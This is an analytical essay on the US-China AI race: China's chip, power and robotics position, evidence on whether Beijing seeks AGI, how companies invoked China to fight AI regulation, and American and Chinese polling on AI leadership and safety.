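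Chinese chip makers' main difficulty is manufacturing. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and China cannot buy them. Chinese chip makers instead print each pattern in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. They aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

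The United States has a very large advantage in AI funding. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford index, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The index also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about 50% more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. On the Brookings podcast, Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres and compute would reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027. Comparisons of private investment leave out Chinese state money, such as a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, but that fund is also meant to support other industries.

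China's advantage in electricity is about as lopsided. American data centres may need 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. China added 540 gigawatts of power plants in 2025, which would produce an average of 90 gigawatts even if they ran at only a sixth of their capacity. Most of that power will go to other users, but China has enough electricity to run less efficient chips. The former White House official David Edelman said on the podcast that in the United States, new power plants wait a very long time for a grid connection, and companies have announced far more data centres than they are on course to finish.

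China is also strong in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China leads on installations in the 2026 Stanford index too, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The American lead in software extends to some machines, though. Chan told Congress that the industry widely regards Tesla and Google's Waymo as the world leaders in self-driving technology.

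### Evidence that Beijing wants adoption

On the podcast, Chan called Chinese policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." The best evidence for this is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. Its targets include a penetration rate for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The document does not mention AGI.

The priorities of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, are similarly practical. They include chips and "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Such plans guide where ministries and provinces put their money and effort, so this one is good evidence of what the government wants most officials to work on, though it would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

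A secret AGI programme would still need chips, and the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state has not gathered them in one place. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others compete with one another, and the start-ups among them are short of compute. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chip makers. A government that expected AGI to decide its competition with the United States within a few years would probably have taken every H200 it could get. The limits make more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which independence from American suppliers matters more than the next model.

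*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It concludes that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Moonshot published Kimi's weights, which fits this view because anyone in the United States can download them. But publishing weights is also a sensible way for a company in second place to win users, and Moonshot could stop at any time.

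### Evidence that China is racing

Several leading Chinese companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as his company's goal. Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University that now calls itself Z.ai, has stated the same goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. These companies build many of China's best models, so their aims matter even if the government has different ones. But they also have commercial reasons to talk this way, because ambitious goals attract investors and researchers.

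Official statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. As evidence against their own view, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Xi's agreement with Trump in September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence" is weaker evidence, because the two leaders applied it to AI as a whole.

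Edelman thinks the idea of a race has deeper roots in China than in the United States. He said on the podcast that a race is central to a political and economic imperative in China, whereas American politicians often talk of one to justify policies after the fact. His view is compatible with Chan's if Chinese leaders see the race as one for industrial strength and independence from foreign technology. In that case, American officials would be right that Beijing is competing hard but wrong to assume that its goal is AGI.

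The Chinese armed forces are clearly interested in AI. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use it for defence and attack. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to help process intelligence. They used only about 100,000 records of military conversations, so their work is better evidence of interest than of a system ready for war.

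None of these military uses requires AGI. An army can adapt existing models to particular jobs, as a factory does. Because Kimi's weights are public, China's armed forces can use it for hacking without Moonshot's help. American planners therefore have reason to worry about Chinese military AI even if Chan is right about Beijing's goals. But that worry is about how quickly the armed forces put models to use, which the published tests do not measure.

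### Whether capability is the safer guide

China hawks in the United States respond to the evidence about adoption by arguing that plans and speeches show what Beijing wants now, and that Xi could change his mind in a week. Chips, power stations and skilled engineers, they argue, take years to build up and remain useful whatever he decides. They conclude that a careful American government should base its preparations on what China could do rather than on its current plans.

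The history of China's chip industry gives the hawks some support. China had wanted its own advanced chips for decades, but Chan told Congress that American restrictions under Trump and Biden turned this ambition into something like the Manhattan Project. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would decide the balance of power, they might pursue it with the same urgency. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but accept that China may come to feel compelled to race.

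China's AI capability is better evidence of what it could do soon than of what it is trying to do. Data centres that train a model to run factory robots could also train one meant to reach AGI, so counting them cannot settle which goal Beijing has, but it does show how quickly China could change goals. China has plenty of electricity and engineers who can build a model about three months behind the best public one, but it would still be short of advanced chips.

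The state could ease that shortage by taking chips from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others and giving them to a single project. Outsiders would probably notice, because Alibaba would have to explain the loss to its cloud customers and shareholders, and laboratories that now publish their weights and methods would stop. In November 2026 Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model.

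## Who made the case, and how it was used against regulation

### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to advise lawmakers and the president. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt became chairman and Robert Work vice chairman. Both had called in November 2017 for a national response to China's AI plan, so they held one of the commission's main conclusions before its work began.

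Several of the 15 commissioners came from technology companies, including Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. Others came from universities, NASA and In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies. The commissioners from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google advised the government to buy more of what their companies sold. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies as the suppliers for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They had competed for such work for years, so the contract can't be attributed to the commission.

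The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications." The commission's main warning was that China could overtake the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change" (quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*).

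Most of the commission's remedies required public money. Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chip manufacturing back to the United States. They expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the years after. The commission also wanted a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat* reported that it also sought a two-generation lead over China in making chips. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists doubling the number of employment-based green cards among the recommendations.

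The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* predicted that the commission's plan would shut down academic exchanges and drive Chinese scholars out of the country. But the commission wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce," according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

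The commission used the threat from China to argue for a larger government role, and it did not present safeguards as an obstacle. It wanted every national security agency to appoint an official responsible for the proper use of AI, and staff to be able to report irresponsible uses.

Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, soon had the chance to act on the commission's advice when he took White House posts on technology and national security in 2021. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, attributed key work on the October 2022 chip controls to a small group that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. All three had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but only Matheny had been a commissioner. Schmidt went on to found the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the commission's work.

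The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the group's worry in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a worry about China in particular. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund the Georgetown centre and the think tank RAND. It had close links with Anthropic but was not selling anything to the Pentagon.

### Companies that invoked China

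Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument before the commission existed. In April 2018, at a hearing about privacy, senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his notes for the hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

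Others reused the argument in later disputes. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds it in campaigns against a federal privacy law, the 2022 antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. In a text that a House committee included in a 2025 hearing record, AI Now Institute (2025) called it cynical to invoke the AI race against antitrust law. It argued that more competition at home would strengthen the American industry, a view the Biden administration had put into an executive order.

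In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." No public evidence of such a project has emerged in the nine years since, and China's 2017 AI plan did not mention one.

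Defence contractors wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been right if he meant government spending alone, but Abiri puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

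Scale AI received a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Wang kept up the campaign after Trump returned to office. On 21 January 2025, he told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

### Aschenbrenner's argument for racing

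Most of these companies treated AI as one more technology in which it would be bad to come second. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that coming second would be a catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses it as a main example of the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

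Aschenbrenner started from the forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible." He expected such systems to take over AI research and quickly produce far more powerful ones, which the leader in AI could use to build better weapons. He imagined superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

He proposed that once it was clear America would win, Washington should offer China a deal rather than use this power to attack it. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would agree to rules to stop superintelligence from spreading. Dario Amodei made a similar proposal the same year, in which a coalition of democracies would offer other countries access to AI's benefits if they gave up trying to compete.

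People who repeated the essay left out that Aschenbrenner was predicting a Chinese effort rather than reporting one. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised to reach AGI. He also wanted much stricter security at AI companies and expected the government to eventually take control of the work. An official who accepted the essay's whole argument would have regulated OpenAI more heavily, at least on security.

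Amadori and colleagues point out that the argument also assumes people will be able to control superintelligence once they have built it. Those who expect to lose control of it agree with much of Aschenbrenner's account of how fast AI will improve, but conclude that the winner of the race would destroy itself along with everyone else. Aschenbrenner's case for racing therefore depends on whether he is right to be confident that researchers will solve this problem in time.

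Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The essay had called for a trillion-dollar build-out of all three. He may have been promoting his investments, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would have invested the same way.

### The argument in disputes over regulation

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on how to oversee AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the transcripts, found that company representatives and senators often appealed to national rivalry. One speaker warned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place."

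In January 2025 David Sacks made the opposite claim about China. He complained that Biden had burdened American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." So opponents of regulation have argued both that regulating AI is what China does and that China would never do it. The first group was right, since China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before some services can open to the public.

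California's SB 1047 was the argument's first big test against a particular bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to test whether they could cause a catastrophe and to be able to shut them down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. The warnings about China may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

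In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its advice on the coming AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. It warned that the Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030," repeating the usual exaggeration of China's 2017 plan. OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let developers train models on copyrighted work. It also proposed that companies get relief from state laws in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Google asked outright for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models.

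House Republicans soon offered more than either company had requested. On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. Arbel and Tokson collected supporters' arguments. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China," and supporters warned in advertisements, "we can't let China get the upper hand." Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

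On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a critic of China, proposed the amendment. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she wanted federal protections for children online before states lost the power to act. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and others who had supported the moratorium voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

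That autumn supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. He presented state regulation as a handicap in a race with America's adversaries. But a president cannot cancel state laws by order, so without an act of Congress the administration had to persuade judges to strike them down one at a time.

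Companies also began to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta set up two super PACs, one of them for California. It also funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements about the AI race ran on Facebook and television. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

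### How much of the race the industry created

In *When the chips are down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and his co-authors Liu, Snell and Hashim made the most detailed case that the industry promoted the race for its own ends. According to their article in Transformer, they followed the race narrative from 2017 through advertisements, congressional testimony, policy submissions, government contracts and the careers of officials. They then compared it with Chinese policy documents and interviewed people who study China.

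They found that the Biden and Trump administrations had used the same story to justify opposite policies. Biden's policy was to deny chips to China so that the United States would reach AGI first, while Trump's was to sell American technology as widely as possible, although his adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." They also found that officials around each president had ties to the organisations pressing for his policy. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

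They concluded that the Chinese government is not committed to a race for AGI, but some of their evidence is ambiguous. China's latest five-year plan refers to exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence," which they read as a sign of caution. It could also be a sign of growing government interest, since the previous year's AI Plus initiative did not mention the subject.

This kind of research can show who made an argument and who gained from it, but not that officials would have decided differently without the lobbying. The armed forces and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to worry about China. David Edelman, the former White House official, doubts that the race drives most American policy. He said on the Brookings podcast that people in the United States make too much of it because it is simpler than the economic reality. The researchers are also connected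 to the dispute, because Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article lists among the groups that shaped Biden's approach. The article discloses the funding.

Rendall and colleagues are more severe, comparing the technology lobby with earlier groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in rivalry, and that exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that "US-associated actors" built almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. That judgement fits Altman's 2017 claim, for which nobody has produced evidence, but not the broader idea of a contest over AI, which Chinese leaders have voiced for years. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies.

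Industry leaders who invoke the race with China disagree about what to do about it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that at an event in September 2025, Amodei said selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country," while Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity in getting American technology into the world. The disagreement shows that there is no single industry plot, and it suggests that the race is more than a lobbying device. It doesn't show that either of them is disinterested, because both positions suit their companies. AMD sells chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them.

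Better evidence of sincerity comes from people who have argued against their own financial interests. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its first recommendation, which would presumably have meant large contracts for American AI companies. Four months later Schmidt and Wang, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, published a paper opposing the project, as Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reported. Wang had bought his advertisement about the AI war only six weeks earlier. The three thought an American attempt to control superintelligence alone might provoke a Chinese cyberattack.

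Other advocates do not sell AI. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes a hearing at which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said that China's eagerness for American chips proved how much AI matters. Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the committee that the technology would transform "every battlefield, and every government."

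A company's financial stake is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. Independent tests confirm that Chinese models are only months behind American ones, as American companies have long warned. The claim that state safety laws would give China the lead needs separate evidence, because it depends on how much those laws would burden American developers.

### Whether regulation would cost the lead

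Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examined that claim most closely. He calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

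Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American models were still ahead in December 2026, but developers have to win the lead again with every new model. This supports his main point that nobody has yet made a lead permanent.

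A short lead can also be an argument against regulation, because a small delay could use it up. How serious this is depends on the kind of delay. In early December 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model trailed by 93 days. If a law made American companies test each model for 30 days before release, the lead in public models would shrink to about 63 days and stay there. The companies could continue their research during the tests, so the rule would do little to slow a race towards AGI inside their laboratories. A law that slowed the research itself by a tenth would be much worse, because the companies would lose over five weeks of progress each year and the whole lead in about two and a half years. This assumes China would keep its present pace, but Chinese laboratories learn a lot from American releases and might slow down too.

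SB 1047 and SB 53 look more like the first kind of law than the second. Their opponents, though, worry less about any single law than about having to follow different laws in fifty states. OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation. Conflicting requirements are a reasonable concern, but they are a reason to adopt a single federal standard, and the 2025 moratorium would have left most of the subject without any standard.

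Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules is the weakest part of his case, because most of it comes from other industries. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. But regulators chose those companies and gave them special help, so their success is evidence for cooperative regulators rather than for more regulation. The American drug agency greatly reduced its median review time, from 26.6 months to about 9.9, after Congress gave it fees and deadlines, but ten months is still longer than any recent estimate of the American lead in AI. Abiri also presents a survey in which 57% of investors wanted clear rules as early evidence about AI, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

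He acknowledges counterexamples. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. In China, regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, to support the industry. Chinese officials evidently think that heavy rules slow developers down. Yet they have kept security reviews and political censorship, and Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of the frontier.

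Abiri's third objection is that if American advances reach other countries within months, racing without safeguards also speeds up the arrival of AI that can help attackers break into networks or make biological weapons. Supporters of the race reply that China will develop these abilities anyway, and that the United States needs the best defences when it does. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for both sides. Anyone can download this Chinese model, which hacks about as well as an American model from June, and no law in California could have prevented that. But American companies were the first to show that such a model was possible.

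## What Americans think about leading China in AI

Opponents of AI regulation warn that it would let China take the lead. In most polls that describe this risk, a majority of American voters still choose regulation, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the wording. Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI, and more think China is ahead than think the United States is.

### Who people think is ahead

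Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. The most common answer is wrong about the best models, since none of the 2026 tests put a Chinese model first overall, but it is easier to defend if respondents were thinking of factory robots or new power stations.

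A poll in 15 countries by the British firm Public First produced almost the opposite result. According to Futurism, 51% of its American respondents thought the United States was leading, 24% chose China and 25% didn't know. Those answers add up to 100%, so no one was counted as thinking the two countries were level. That explains only part of the difference, because even if everyone who told Pew the countries were equal had picked the United States, the share choosing it would have been only 30%. Many people probably have no firm opinion and answer differently depending on how a pollster asks.

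Americans saw China as strong in AI before DeepSeek. For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of GovAI's 2019 survey report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked each respondent to rate one country's AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about China, 52% rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States. Jeffrey Ding's index had recently put China's AI capability at about half of America's.

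### How much they want to lead

Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The answers varied widely by party and age:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |
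| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead in AI, by 43% to 30%, but much less likely to think it was very important for the US to lead. The same was true of women compared with men. If alarm about China produced support for racing, we would expect the opposite. Other differences between these groups could explain the pattern, but it suggests that persuading people of China's strength isn't enough to make them want a race.

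RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) has a stronger headline than Pew's survey, but the results differ less than the headlines do. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest." At least 6 was the rating given by 72%, close to the 77% who told Pew that leading was at least somewhat important. Only 37% gave a 10, so RAND's "majority" who see leadership as crucial depends on also counting scores of 8 and 9, which brings the total to about 56%.

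RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. The scores were nearly identical to those for American leadership, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% at least a 6. After RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, people who said they were more familiar with AI gave American leadership a higher rating, but they were not noticeably more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND inferred that people support American leadership largely to seize AI's opportunities, while their worry about China comes from broader attitudes to that country.

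The first inference is plausible, though people who like AI may both use it more and want more of it. The second is weaker, because someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works might still worry about Chinese AI out of fear of China's armed forces. RAND itself noted that concern about China had not stopped Americans from making DeepSeek's app the most downloaded in both main app stores in January 2025.

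Neither Pew nor RAND asked what people would give up to lead China in AI. Competition with China ranks near the bottom when pollsters list it beside other goals. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

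### When pollsters name the price

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were more hostile to it than other voters. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities accepted stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness, but also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Those wishes are compatible, since a government can regulate its own companies while restricting what they sell to China.

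The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, found larger majorities for caution in a poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI." But the institute had described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

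Other pollsters have described the choice differently. Fox News contrasted careful development with staying ahead of China, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Politico's *Poll* (2026) gave a downside for each option. The options in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) did not mention China, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked only whether people would accept slower development.

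| Poll | Respondents | Case for speed | Case for caution | Chose speed | Chose caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI | 23% | 50% |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Stay ahead of countries like China | Manage risks to the US | 2 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
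| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement | Beat China, even with fewer safeguards | Make AI safe, even if China develops faster | 42% | 42% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Help American companies develop AI quickly | Check models for risks such as bioweapons | 19% | 69% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Avoid slowing development | Make companies meet independent safety standards | 9% | 86% |

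The tie among MAGA voters partly reflects who they are, but Trump voters as a whole also answered differently when the wording changed. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 60% of Trump voters chose safety review and 24% chose speed. Politico, whose question mentioned that China might develop AI faster, found 54% support for safety among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement and 42% among those within it. Naming China therefore seems to reduce Trump voters' support for caution by 6 to 18 points, although some of that gap may come from differences between the two samples.

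The pattern is similar for age. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for safety review was highest among voters aged 65 and over, at 78%, compared with 55% among those under 35. When Fox News mentioned China in its poll, older voters were more inclined to move ahead with AI. Pew found that older people care most about American leadership, so perhaps they want both safety review and an American lead, and favour the lead when a pollster makes them choose.

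Support for caution also depends on whether it means rules or delay. Another Politico poll, in September 2026, asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Respondents were split, even though 63% thought that outcome was a real possibility (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Voters readily accept safety standards that might slow companies down but are much less sure about losing the lead, so supporters and opponents of regulation can both cite polls.

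### An early experiment with three messages

Comparing polls by different companies can only suggest what wording does. For the 2019 report published by GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of different messages directly by assigning them to respondents at random. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

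- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the contest could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

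Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.05).

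Only the arms-race article made a difference. Zhang and Dafoe estimated that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article had no clear effect, but even the people who read no article had just learned of a race with China, so the experiment could measure only what an article added to that message. The common-humanity article changed little, even though it carried the same warning about war as the arms-race article. Perhaps Hawking's appeal to humanity distracted readers from the danger, or perhaps they paid more attention to Musk.

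The experiment took place before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek, when few people had used a capable AI model. Americans then saw some room for cooperation. On average, they put the chance that the United States and China could work together on five AI governance problems at 40% to 48%, depending on the problem. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which used a different question, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the two countries.

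### Chinese and American preferences compared

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared public opinion in China and the United States with opinion in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each influenced people's choices.

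Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that China and the United States differ from the rest because, as the dominant AI powers, they have more to lose from shared rules. That explanation would fit the Chinese result better than the American one, because Americans did not clearly prefer national rules.

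Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). These results do not measure how much either public wants to win an AI race, because the hypothetical regulations did not mention a rival. A Chinese respondent, for example, might prefer national rules out of trust in the Chinese government rather than hostility to the United States.

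### Whether opinion drives policy

These polls can show which policies would be popular, but a policy that matches public opinion may have other causes. Politicians and companies can also shape public opinion. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people's high opinion of Chinese AI might come from news stories about China catching up. Company advertisements and presidential speeches have since repeated that story for years. If those advertisements and speeches shaped the answers RAND collected in 2025, the agreement RAND found between the public and the White House is poor evidence that the White House was following the public.

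The president and the public disagree about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults in the September 2026 AP-NORC survey, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 65% of respondents said government review of the most advanced models should be compulsory, and 22% said it should be voluntary. Six companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that autumn.

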